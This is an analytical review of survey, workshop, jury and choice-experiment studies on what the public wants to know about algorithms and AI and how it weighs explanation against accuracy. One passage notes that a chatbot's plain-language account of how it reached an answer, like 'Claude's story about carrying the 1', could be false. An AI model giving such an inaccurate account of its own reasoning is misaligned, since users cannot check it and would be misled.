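BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), which informed the British recording standard, reports on four weeks of discussions about public-sector algorithms with people from across the UK. The researchers recruited 36 people, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample, and 32 finished. Most participants began with little idea of what an algorithm was, and hardly any knew that public bodies used algorithms. They considered software that scores video job interviews, a system that helps police decide where to send officers, and a car park with number-plate cameras.

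Partway through, 33 participants ranked nine kinds of information. A kind earned nine points each time a participant ranked it first and one point each time a participant ranked it last. After further discussion, the researchers drew up a final list of ten, based on everything they had heard.

| Kind of information | What the card covered | Average score | Place in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
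| Description | How the algorithm works, when it is used, how staff use the result | 7.21 | 1 |
| Purpose | Why the organisation uses it, and why it is better than a human decision | 7.18 | 2 |
| Risks | Possible bias and other problems, and how the organisation deals with them | 5.82 | 7 |
| Impact | Who is affected | 5.70 | 8 |
| Data | What data the algorithm uses and where it comes from | 5.12 | 5 |
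| Contact | How to ask questions, raise concerns or appeal | 4.42 | 3 |
| Human oversight | Who is responsible and who steps in if something goes wrong | 3.88 | 6 |
| Technicalities | Failure rates, how often anyone checks the algorithm, how long it has been in use | 3.52 | 10 |
| Commercial information | Which companies are involved and what the contract costs | 2.15 | 9 |
| Data privacy | How the organisation handles personal data | Not ranked | 4 |

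Description and purpose came top both times, and technicalities ended up last. Description, the category closest to mechanism, came first, with a lead of a single point over purpose across all 33 people. The question on its card was "how does the algorithm work?" The technicalities category was mostly about the system's track record, so its low ranking doesn't show that people are indifferent to how a system works.

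When participants asked how a system works, they wanted a short, clear and fairly non-technical summary of the algorithm's role, much of which would fit in a use disclosure. It is harder to explain why they ranked failure rates low, because they had also asked for pilot studies to prove that a system worked, and many assumed that public bodies couldn't afford good systems. The word "technicalities" may have put them off. If an official followed the final list literally, the claimant's letter might omit the line from the council's notice that would be most useful to her, which says that the model makes more mistakes with people whose earnings vary.

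Contact details rose from sixth place to third once people began designing notices. One participant said, "I need to know who to contact if it goes wrong". The groups settled on two tiers of information. A sign or letter would give the description, the purpose and a contact, and a website would hold everything else. They made some exceptions to full publication, mainly because they feared criminals could exploit the police data.

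Participants thought a public body couldn't call itself transparent without such a website, but hardly any expected to read it unless something had gone wrong. They expected journalists and researchers to go through it and report any problems. When BritainThinks asked 32 participants which kind of access mattered most, only 9% chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Some came to value expert access more in later sessions, after seeing how much there was to read.

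On that question, the largest group, 38%, chose simple information for citizens about decisions that affect them directly. Another 31% chose detailed technical information about such decisions. Although that is only ten people, it is too many to support the idea that the public always wants simple information. Together, the two answers show that most participants cared more about their own cases than about algorithms in general.

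### When the decision is about you

Participants who imagined applying for a job wanted to know the criteria the software would score them on, so they could prepare and, if they failed, understand why. For the car park, a clear sign was enough. One participant complained that decisions on government financial support came without reasons: "All you get is a yes or a no." That complaint would apply equally to decisions made entirely by officials.

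The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which had commissioned this work, returned to the subject a year later in *AI Governance* (2022), for which researchers held two rounds of focus groups with 41 people and polled 4,120 UK adults. In one example, close to the claimant's situation, the tax authority uses AI to look for signs of fraud and passes suspicious cases to investigators. Participants wanted a report naming the specific piece of information that had caused the system to flag them and the kinds of data it used besides tax records. One wanted to know "the criteria used that caused me to be flagged up" to clear their name.

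These participants asked for a decision explanation. The claimant would learn from the council's notice that its model uses payroll data, but only the letter about her own score would provide what they asked for.

Their requests depended on the example. Job applicants again wanted the scoring criteria. For a mental health chatbot, people were less interested in how it arrived at its replies than in whether professionals had helped design it, how well it had been tested and how to reach a human. For news recommendations, several people would have been satisfied with a line saying they were seeing one article because they had read another. In the poll, the expectation that people should be able to find out how AI reaches a decision was stronger for uses that could do more harm.

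CDEI concluded that people should at least know that AI is involved in a decision and be able to find out which of their data it uses. This supports use disclosure as a starting point. But these participants expected more when a system might get them accused of fraud or lose them a job.

### Questions in people's own words

People ranking cards can choose only from what researchers have written on the cards. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) first let people ask their own questions. They interviewed 24 people with little or no knowledge of AI and asked them to imagine voting on whether to adopt a system. Half, mostly job-seekers and the counsellors who advise them, considered an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service that would have predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half, mainly retired people and care workers,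 considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's health.

Each participant had 15 minutes to ask anything, and a researcher answered. For the next 15 minutes, they could also consult a list of questions that earlier researchers had gathered from AI practitioners.

The researchers put 187 questions under "system specifications", 89 under usage, 69 under context and 43 under data. Specifications made up almost half, but the category is so broad that this share may not reflect strong demand for technical detail. The paper's subtotals allow a finer count.

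| What people asked about | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal characteristics or other inputs the system considers | 31 | Why does it take this into account? |
| What the system can do | 34 | How does the wristband work? |
| Errors, limits and reliability | 51 | How quickly can you report a false alarm? |
| Outputs, overall logic, learning and type of algorithm | 57 | What kind of algorithm is it? |
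| The meaning of technical terms | 14 | What does "trained" mean? |
| How people and organisations would use it | 89 | Can you shower with it on? |
| Why it exists, who is responsible and what might follow | 69 | What is the benefit for society? |
| Data | 43 | Where does the training data come from? |

Only the 57 questions in the fourth row come close to being about how the system works internally, and even some of those were about its outputs. They make up about 15% of the total, and most repeated the practitioners' list word for word. The counts are approximate because the paper's subtotals for context add up to 78, not 69. Participants also asked most of their questions about data after seeing the list. Before that, they tended to ask about the system's design and the intentions behind it.

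People did ask about one kind of specification, the inputs, without prompting. Of the 31 questions about inputs, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, and most came before participants saw the list. They wanted to know which characteristics counted, how much and why. The British participants wanted to know similar things about job interviews and tax fraud.

Participants who saw high risks in a system tended to ask why anyone wanted to deploy it, while those who saw low risks asked how to operate it. Questions about intention were more common for the employment algorithm, and one job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. To answer such questions, the council would need to justify the system as a whole, as Pamuk recommends, because explaining a decision or mapping the system's network would not answer them.

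The voting task probably encouraged this, since someone deciding whether a country should adopt an algorithm has more reason to ask about its purpose than someone whose payment is late. With only 24 people, a few talkative participants could also have changed the totals. Still, participants' questions changed when they saw the list, so any survey that provides one may influence what people say they want to know. Participants said the list had drawn their attention to technical matters they hadn't considered, and that they found this very useful. The fact that they hadn't asked about those matters earlier therefore doesn't prove that they had no interest in them.

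Some people preferred to rely on someone else's judgement. They wanted to know what family members or the employment service's staff thought, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?"

### People who already know they are using AI

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of AI, 94 AI builders and 56 policymakers who regulate AI. When asked to pick the two things that mattered most to them in using generative AI, all three groups most often chose accurate output and the protection of their personal data. Builders were more likely than end-users to choose understanding how the AI works. About a third of policymakers chose knowing that an output came from AI, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders.

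Smith and colleagues also gave respondents short scenarios and looked at which kinds of information they placed among the three most useful. All respondents imagined asking a chatbot where the Magnetic North Pole is, and end-users then imagined asking what might cause a headache lasting more than four hours.

| Information offered with the answer | North Pole, all 400 | Headache, 250 end-users |
|---|---|---|
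| A plain explanation of how the chatbot got its answer | 74% | 66% |
| Sources | 64% | 74% |
| How confident the chatbot is | 48% | 39% |
| What the training data was | 20% | 22% |
| What the chatbot should and shouldn't be used for | 14% | 44% |
| A label saying that AI wrote the text | 14% | 7% |
| How to report a wrong or harmful answer | 8% | 8% |
| Findings of independent audits | 6% | 4% |

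Smith and colleagues argue that AI disclosure shouldn't be equated with transparency because respondents gave it low priority, and they criticise laws that focus on it, including Article 50 of the AI Act. But their scenarios began by telling respondents that they were using a chatbot, so a label would have added nothing. The other question was also about what matters when people "use generative AI tools". The results show that disclosure is a low priority for people who already know they are using AI, but they reveal very little about someone like the claimant, who doesn't know that a model scored her.

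The popularity of plain explanations should be interpreted with similar care. In the headache scenario, the explanation began, "I reviewed medical articles and health websites to list the most common causes". Like Claude's story about carrying the 1, that sentence could be false, and respondents could not tell. Users can at least open the sources and check them.

The share of end-users who chose a statement of the chatbot's limits rose from 12% in the North Pole scenario to 44% in the headache scenario, where their health was involved. In the builders' second scenario, they compared models for a product, and 77% put at least one item about governance, such as an audit or an evaluation, among their top three, up from 56% in the first scenario. Few end-users chose audits, but they were judging a single answer, and audits might well have seemed more important if they had been deciding whether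 a hospital should buy the chatbot. In a focus group of about 20 end-users, one participant asked of AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

Few end-users know the documents in which developers publish most of their information. System cards were known to or used by 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. For model cards, the figures were 32% of end-users, 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. End-users who knew system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

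Smith and colleagues measured unmet demand for 13 features. They converted each feature's average importance to a scale of 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said their AI tool provided it. The average gap is 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers in the paper's text, but 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0 in a note to one of its figures. The gap is largest for end-users in both sets of numbers, and only 28% of end-users said current practice met their needs very well.

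The gaps depend on what people notice as well as what companies provide. For example, 121 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available for their tool, and the calculation excludes such answers. A company could publish an audit and still have a large gap because its users hadn't found it.

The survey also doesn't represent any country's public, though it is informative about regular users of chatbots. End-users had to use generative AI in their main occupation, about two-thirds of all respondents were under 35, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. The researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts.

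### Patients and hospital staff

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 72% said it was extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them about any use of AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Nearly half didn't know whether a provider had already used AI in their care (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*).

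Pew's 72% is the best evidence here of wide support for use disclosure, because its sample is designed to represent all US adults. It differs less from Smith and colleagues' 13–15% than it seems to, because Pew's respondents rated one item on its own and were thinking about a use of AI that someone else might not tell them about. The 72% doesn't show that they would choose a notice over an explanation of their diagnosis.

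A notice that AI was used might not satisfy patients, either. *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents felt they had "not too much" control or none over the use of AI in their care, which is a little milder than the headline. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports from the same survey that people were open to AI for many tasks but largely wanted a human to review its work. They were least willing to let it decide insurance claims. A patient who learns that AI read her scan may most want to know whether a doctor has looked at it too.

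*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), a Geneva University Hospitals study published in November, found much the same priority. The researchers held six workshops with a panel of health professionals, other hospital staff, medical students, patients and carers. Twenty-nine people answered the opening questionnaire, and between 20 and 29 attended each workshop. In the second workshop, participants classified 18 items as essential, useful or accessory.

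| Item | Rated essential |
|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | 84% |
| The factors that determined the output | 68% |
| The model's confidence | 68% |
| Documentation of the training data | 68% |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% |
| Independent oversight, such as audits | 52% |
| How the model works in general | 24% |
| Environmental impact | 4% |

The top-ranked item was not a kind of information. Among the items that were, the panel ranked the reasons for a particular output well above a general account of the model. The order of notice and reasons is much less certain, because the percentages are consistent with a panel of 25, in which case the difference between the two was only two people.

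The researchers also checked whether people would ask for something different if they knew more. Participants rated how much transparency they would need before they accepted AI in each of five situations, from a public information chatbot to a tool that recommends treatment. They then heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods of explaining AI and their limits, and rated the situations again. The averages rose by only 0.1 to 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, far less than the differences between individuals. Even after the briefing, the general account of the model averaged only 7.1, compared with 8.6 for the determining factors.

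This is some evidence against the idea that laypeople overlook mechanism only because they haven't heard of it. But the briefing was short, and the small group of volunteers included several software developers. It also covered explainability methods in general rather than what an expert might discover inside a particular model.

In the first workshop, where the researchers set no agenda, participants wrote 275 notes about what they liked and disliked in AI and what they wanted from transparency. Of these, 45 were about how AI works and its limits, 45 were about sources, and 14 were about communication, including disclosure of AI use. Some notes expressed opinions rather than requests, so the totals aren't a ranking. But they suggest that people have questions about how AI works, even if they don't consider a general description essential.

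### Worry about black boxes

The strongest apparent evidence for public interest in how models work comes from Allegheny County, which uses the Family Screening Tool. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) asked residents in April and May 2021 about local government's use of algorithms. Lack of transparency was the most common of several possible worries, at 73%. Residents were less often worried about too little public involvement (65%) and about outsiders, including the police, getting access to the data (also 65%).

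Respondents had to say how much they shared a concern about "black boxes", which the questionnaire described as cases where "little is made known about how an algorithm works". This wording combines two complaints, so someone who agrees may want the county to explain how its models work, or may simply object that it uses them without telling anyone. The phrase "black boxes" also encourages a worried answer.

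Only 8% said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used to help make decisions, and another 25% weren't sure. Most people were therefore worried about systems they couldn't name. They may have felt strongly about secrecy, but few could have compared a notice about the child-welfare tool with an explanation of its scores. Over half also disagreed that there was enough accountability for these tools, so part of the 73% may reflect a desire for someone to be held accountable.

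This survey, with 1,566 completed questionnaires, is much larger than the workshops. But the respondents came from a register of people who had volunteered for research, and only about one in five of those invited took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. This weighting can't correct for volunteers being more interested in the subject than other residents.

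### How much the answers can settle

High ratings are a poor guide to priorities. In Smith and colleagues' survey, every group's average rating for every feature fell between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. End-users gave AI labels 4.33, yet few respondents put them among the three most useful features in either chatbot scenario. In Geneva, 25 of the 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire called AI transparency important or very important. Thirteen of the 29 had never come across the idea, and at least nine of those 13 still gave it one of these ratings. These studies didn't ask anyone to accept a less accurate system in return for transparency, so respondents could call it important without giving anything up.

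People's choices and questions suggest that what they want to know depends on how they encounter AI. When they don't know whether AI is involved, they want to be told. When a system judges them, they also want to know which factors counted, and when they use a chatbot, they want help checking its answers. Studies of small groups in Britain, Austria and Switzerland used quite different methods and all found interest in which factors counted, so one researcher's wording is less likely to have produced the result. The groups are too small to establish how common this interest is or whether it outweighs the wish to be told that AI is involved.

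Studies fairly consistently find that laypeople rarely ask for an explanation of a model's internal computation, but this is weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability. None of these researchers offered people a mechanistic explanation that experts had tested by intervening on the network. The closest items were vague, such as "how it works" or "general model functioning". A person who ranks those low may still want a specialist to look for a hidden fault. The British participants expected experts to examine published information for them, but nobody asked whether they would want experts to examine the model itself.

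## What people would give up for an explanation

The council could write the claimant a clearer letter if it replaced its neural network with the formula that counts only address changes and late documents. But if the formula made more mistakes, officers would delay the rent of a larger number of honest people. The claimant might still prefer the formula, or she might care more about not having her own rent delayed by mistake.

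Studies of the wider public appear to contradict each other. In the late-2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of UK residents thought an AI decision should always come with an explanation, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation. But in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues found that Americans leaned towards accuracy when they couldn't have both.

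Before choosing among several statements, the British respondents read that AI systems often aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than people can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system made a decision. The 62% seems to include the 37% who thought that humans, not computers, should make the decisions and be able to explain them. If so, only about 25% wanted a computer to decide and always give an explanation, though that is still three times as many as put accuracy first. People aged 18 to 34 most often chose the statement that an explanation is sometimes worth a loss of accuracy, while people aged 55 and over most often chose human decision-makers.

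Nobody told these respondents how much accuracy they would lose. Someone who wants an explanation "always" may be imagining a few extra mistakes, and might answer differently if the number of mistakes doubled.

### High ratings, then a lean towards accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first four, participants rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important", the average was about 3.7 in representative samples from both the United States and Britain. The typical rating in the first study was 5 for a system that reviews parole cases, 3 for one that reports political news and 2 for one that organises photographs. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a human.

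The fourth study tested two possible reasons for these differences. Participants considered systems that allocate vaccines, send out first responders after a hurricane, review insurance claims, choose job applicants and give standby passengers seats on a flight. For each system, the researchers varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. A housing-benefit check probably involves both, since the claimant may be unable to pay her rent and the council has a limited budget.

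In the fifth study, participants rated how important explanations were for four versions of each system, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate versions, but the average never fell below 3.72. People therefore seem to want explanations for more than protection against unreliable systems.

Participants had to weigh accuracy against explanation only in the last two studies. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". Zero, in the middle, meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. In the larger study, with 1,344 people representative of the US population by age, race and gender, the average was −0.32. High stakes moved it a further 0.28 towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.15, though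 the researchers call these effects extremely small.

The average preference for accuracy was modest. The published test statistics imply that answers had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 1.4. The average answer was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many people must have leaned the other way. This is a little surprising, because one end of the slider was a system that was never right. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have inflated the value of accuracy by defining it in terms of "mistakes", which people dislike.

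Researchers have called attitudes to explanation "capricious" because the conditions that make people rate explanation most highly also make them readier to sacrifice it. That seems too harsh. A rating measures how much people want something, but it can't predict what they will choose when they also want something else. Someone facing heart surgery may care more than someone having a mole removed about both the surgeon's skill and the surgeon's willingness to answer questions, and may still choose skill if she can have only one.

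The same gap may exist among professionals. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, but the researchers didn't ask them to accept less accuracy in return.

### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public to hear evidence and reach a view on a question of policy. Two such juries, which van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses and discussed three systems in small groups:

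- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but it was always possible to trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B was as accurate as an expert. People could know which variables mattered to it but not how they mattered.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

They then voted on which system to use in each of four situations.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important for the individual |
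|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) | 10 (28%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) | 13 (36%) |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) | 24 (67%) |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) | 26 (72%) |

In the two health cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Others pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis.

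Jurors saw more use for an explanation in the other two cases. A rejected applicant could improve her next application, and an offender could work on whatever had counted against him. They also doubted that accuracy mattered as much in these cases. Several people might be equally good for a job, and the data behind a prediction about reoffending might be subjective or biased. With an explainable system, people would have a better chance of noticing the bias and challenging the decision.

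The claimant's situation is more like the job applicant's and the offender's than the stroke patient's, because she can correct a wrong date or send her documents earlier, and because the council's records of past fraud reflect whom officers chose to investigate. The juries therefore give some reason to think that the public would want her to have an explanation even if it made the model somewhat less accurate.

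But the jurors would give up only a limited amount of accuracy for an explanation. System A didn't win a majority in any of the four cases. Even in the case about offenders, 21 of the 36 jurors chose a system at least as accurate as a human expert over one with full explanations. In recruitment, the compromise, System B, was the most popular choice. It won 14 of the 18 votes in Coventry, while Manchester's votes were split equally among the three systems.

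The witnesses may also have affected the votes. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, who could describe what a wrong decision would mean for the people affected. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a reoffender's victim might have made accuracy seem more urgent in those cases.

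The great majority of jurors gave up explanations in the health cases, but some still raised accountability. One asked who would be responsible if System C made a fatal mistake. An explanation of how the system reached its diagnosis wouldn't settle that question, which is for the hospital or the system's maker to answer.

### Putting numbers on the exchange

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between systems that differ in several ways. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects the choice without asking anyone to rate it. The result depends heavily on how the researchers define "transparency" and how much they vary the other features.

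König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, surveyed more than 3,000 people in samples representative of the German population. Participants considered algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. In each of ten rounds they could choose one of two algorithms or no algorithm at all. Effectiveness meant the share of all burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicted. The algorithms also differed in their cost to each household, in whether stakeholders had a say in the design, and in three levels of transparency:

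- only the software company can see how the algorithm works;
- the organisation that uses it, such as the police, also understands its general logic;
- independent experts test and scrutinise it thoroughly.

Transparency made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but only by about as much as a gain of 4 to 6 percentage points in effectiveness would. Participants valued scrutiny by independent experts no more than giving the police insight into the algorithm. König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency for "small effectiveness gains" and will do little to counterbalance officials who care mainly about performance.

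It is debatable whether the performance people would give up is small. In the first study, the algorithms predicted 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries, and participants valued insight for the police at 4.5 percentage points. Starting from 5%, a gain of that size would nearly double the number of burglaries predicted. Some participants saw algorithms that predicted 85% to 95% of cases, and they valued transparency at more than 6 points. Raising skin cancer detection from 85% to 91% would reduce missed cancers from 15 per 100 to 9.

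However, participants may not have been thinking about such consequences. Those who saw the very weak algorithms were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw the very strong ones. In the first study, some participants learned that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries, and this made no difference either. Participants seem to have compared the numbers on the screen without a firm idea of what counts as good performance.

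The experiment also left out false alarms. König and colleagues deliberately used a single performance measure to keep the task simple, so participants never had to consider someone whom the police watch for no good reason. Such a person would have learned nothing under any of the three levels of transparency. The experiment shows how much people value oversight by the police or by experts, but it doesn't measure demand for explanations of decisions.

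Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested a form of transparency closer to public information in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. They asked 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019 to choose between systems for processing work visas and parking permits. The details of the algorithm were either available on request or not publicly available. The parking scenario had two versions, in which officials had either little or a lot of discretion over who got a permit.

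The most direct test of how much people value an explanation of a decision is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), an experiment with people who might need one themselves. In it, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each system offered either a "meaningful explanation" or none, and wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

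The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a system, averaged over all the other features.

| Feature | Visas (Horvath and colleagues) | Parking permits (Horvath and colleagues) | Hiring (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation or information | 3 (details on request) | 3–5 (details on request) | 13 (meaningful explanation) |
| Chance to appeal | 9 | 11–12 | 16 |
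| Human involvement | 4 (human makes 75% of the decision) | 1–3 (human makes 75% of the decision) | 27 (human decides, with AI screening or advice) |
| Better performance | 18 (99% accurate instead of 80%) | 11–15 (99% accurate instead of 80%) | 29 (10% wrongly rejected instead of 30%) |
| Independent bias audit | Not tested | Not tested | 7 |

Of the features in the table, performance mattered most for visas and in hiring, although a human role came very close in hiring. The table leaves out cost, but in Horvath's experiment, raising the fee from £10 to £1,000 for a visa, or from £10 to £100 for a parking permit, put people off more than poor accuracy did. In every case, people gave more weight to an appeal than to an explanation or information about the algorithm. This supports the view that people want a working remedy as well as reasons, although an explanation might help them use the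 remedy.

A meaningful explanation influenced the job seekers far more than details on request influenced the British respondents. The job seekers were imagining a decision about themselves, while most of the British respondents would never need a British visa. A reason for your own rejection is also more useful than a technical document you would have to ask for. But the word "meaningful" may have made the explanation more appealing, and the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure what caused the gap.

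Performance mattered most to the job seekers, but an explanation also had a substantial effect. It affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points. An explanation and an appeal together mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as exact rates of exchange.

Wang and colleagues found that job seekers did not value explanations or the chance to appeal more when the system made more mistakes. This suggests that they don't want explanations only as a way to catch mistakes. They may see both as a sign of respect that they are owed even when the system is very accurate, or they may doubt that an appeal would work in an organisation whose system makes so many mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, but on either one the council would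 be unwise to assume that claimants will stop asking for reasons if the model improves.

### Why the studies disagree

The British survey let people reject having a computer make the decision, and 37% did, whereas Nussberger's slider and the juries' ballot offered only AI systems. In the hiring experiment, the researchers varied the human role and the explanation separately, and the human role had about twice as much influence. Many of the 37% may therefore have cared mainly about who decides.

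In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. In three of the four cases, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker, who they thought could better understand context and consider things missing from the data. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have made automated decisions more acceptable.

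People don't always want a human to decide, though. When British officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to limit the human share of the decision to 25%. The human option also doesn't fully explain the difference between the surveys. Even without the 37%, British respondents who always wanted an explanation outnumbered those who put accuracy first by three to one.

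Much of the remaining difference may come from how the studies presented accuracy. The British survey described it in general terms, while the choice experiments gave exact figures and the juries heard how each system compared with an expert. People find it easier to give up an unspecified amount of accuracy than to accept that a system will wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants.

Participants could also take the accuracy figures for granted. When Horvath and colleagues wrote that 99% of an algorithm's decisions were correct, participants didn't have to wonder who had measured this or what counted as correct. A real claimant would have to trust the council's figure. One reason to want an explanation or an audit is to check whether a claim about accuracy is true, and participants don't have that reason when the accuracy is a given. These studies may therefore underestimate how much people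 would want explanations in real life.

People may also mean more by "accuracy" than researchers do. Bosri and colleagues found that participants considered unfair or manipulated outcomes inaccurate. Someone who chooses an accurate model over an explainable one may assume that an accurate model treats people fairly, which a high overall score doesn't guarantee.

Deliberation is a less convincing explanation of the disagreement. Nussberger's participants leaned towards accuracy after reading a few pages of instructions, so people don't need five days of evidence to reach that view. The jurors may have needed that long to work out why an explanation matters more to an offender than to a stroke patient. But they voted on each case only after hearing the evidence, so we can't tell from their votes whether the evidence changed their minds.

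The type of decision clearly mattered to the jurors, but researchers haven't found a simple rule for when people put explanations first. High stakes don't fully explain the preference. They moved Nussberger's participants slightly towards accuracy, yet the jurors valued explanations most in criminal justice, where a mistake could take away someone's freedom. Whether the decision concerns health doesn't explain it either, since the Germans gave transparency much the same weight for burglaries as for skin cancer. The jurors' own reasons suggest that the preference depends more on whether the person affected could do something with the explanation. That would also account for the German result, because the insight was for the police or the clinic and gave a suspect no more to act on than a patient.

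The job seekers had to prefer one system in every pair, even if they thought both unacceptable, so their choices show which system they would rather face but not that they consent to either. On a five-point scale, their average belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring was 2.85, below the midpoint, while their average intention to apply to employers that use it was 3.24. People who need a job will put up with a system they don't consider legitimate.

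### Other countries and other results

Most of the studies that ask people to trade accuracy directly against explanation come from the United States, Britain and Germany. The evidence from other countries is mainly about health. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 choice experiments published between 2021 and 2026. They come from 27 studies, including seven from China, six from Australia, and others from Singapore, South Korea, South Africa, Ghana and Denmark. Some surveyed clinicians instead of patients or the public.

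Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. This suggests that the priority people give to performance in health care is not limited to a few Western countries. Another feature came first in the other 13 uses, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise that preferences depend on what the AI is for.

These rankings can depend on which versions of a feature are tested, because researchers usually calculate its relative importance from the difference between its best and worst versions. If one experiment compares systems that detect 85% and 95% of cancers, and another compares 50% with 95%, accuracy will probably look much more important in the second, even if the participants have identical preferences. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues don't compare the size of the importance weights between studies.

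This may partly explain why patients in some dermatology surveys cared more about explainability than accuracy. The review article *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes these surveys by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Patients who had already used AI cared even more about explainability (29.5%) and less about accuracy (16.0%). And 41.6% said they wouldn't rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. These patients seem to disagree with the British jurors, who overwhelmingly chose the unexplained system for strokes and kidneys. But a skin check is usually less urgent than a stroke, and a patient with a suspicious mole has time to ask questions.

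The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally supported the use of AI but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead the decisions. The hospitals recruited whoever was available, so the results don't represent national populations. They are good evidence that the wish for explanations is widespread and that many patients also want a human in charge. But patients didn't have to choose between accuracy and explanation, so the results don't show how much accuracy they would give up.

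### Do accuracy and explanation really conflict?

These experiments would matter less if people could have both accuracy and an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, but note in their paper that this isn't always so. Van der Veer and colleagues also assumed a trade-off for the juries, and chose accuracy levels to offer clear choices rather than to match real systems. They point out that a fairly simple model can sometimes perform as well as a complex one. Developers could also run a simple model alongside a complex one and show people the results of both.

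The council can find out whether it faces a trade-off by testing the formula and the network on a random sample of past claims that neither has seen, after officers have checked which were fraudulent. Suppose the network catches 62 of every 100 fraudulent claims and the formula catches 60, with the same number of honest people checked. The Germans in König's experiments would on average have given up more than two points just for the police to understand their own algorithm. If the network caught 90 and the formula 60, the case for the network would be much stronger.

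There may be no simple model that can do a chatbot's job. A two-input formula can score a benefit claim, but it can't answer a question about a lodger's rent. Without a simple model, the choice is between a chatbot that is hard to explain and no chatbot, or between a better and a worse explanation of the same chatbot.

An organisation can also use SHAP or counterfactual methods to explain a complex model after training it, without reducing its accuracy. But such explanations can mislead, so the claimant may have to choose between an accurate model with an unreliable explanation and a simpler model with a reliable one. None of these experiments offered that choice. Participants saw explanations that were "meaningful" or "complete", and nobody asked what they would give up to be sure that an explanation was true.

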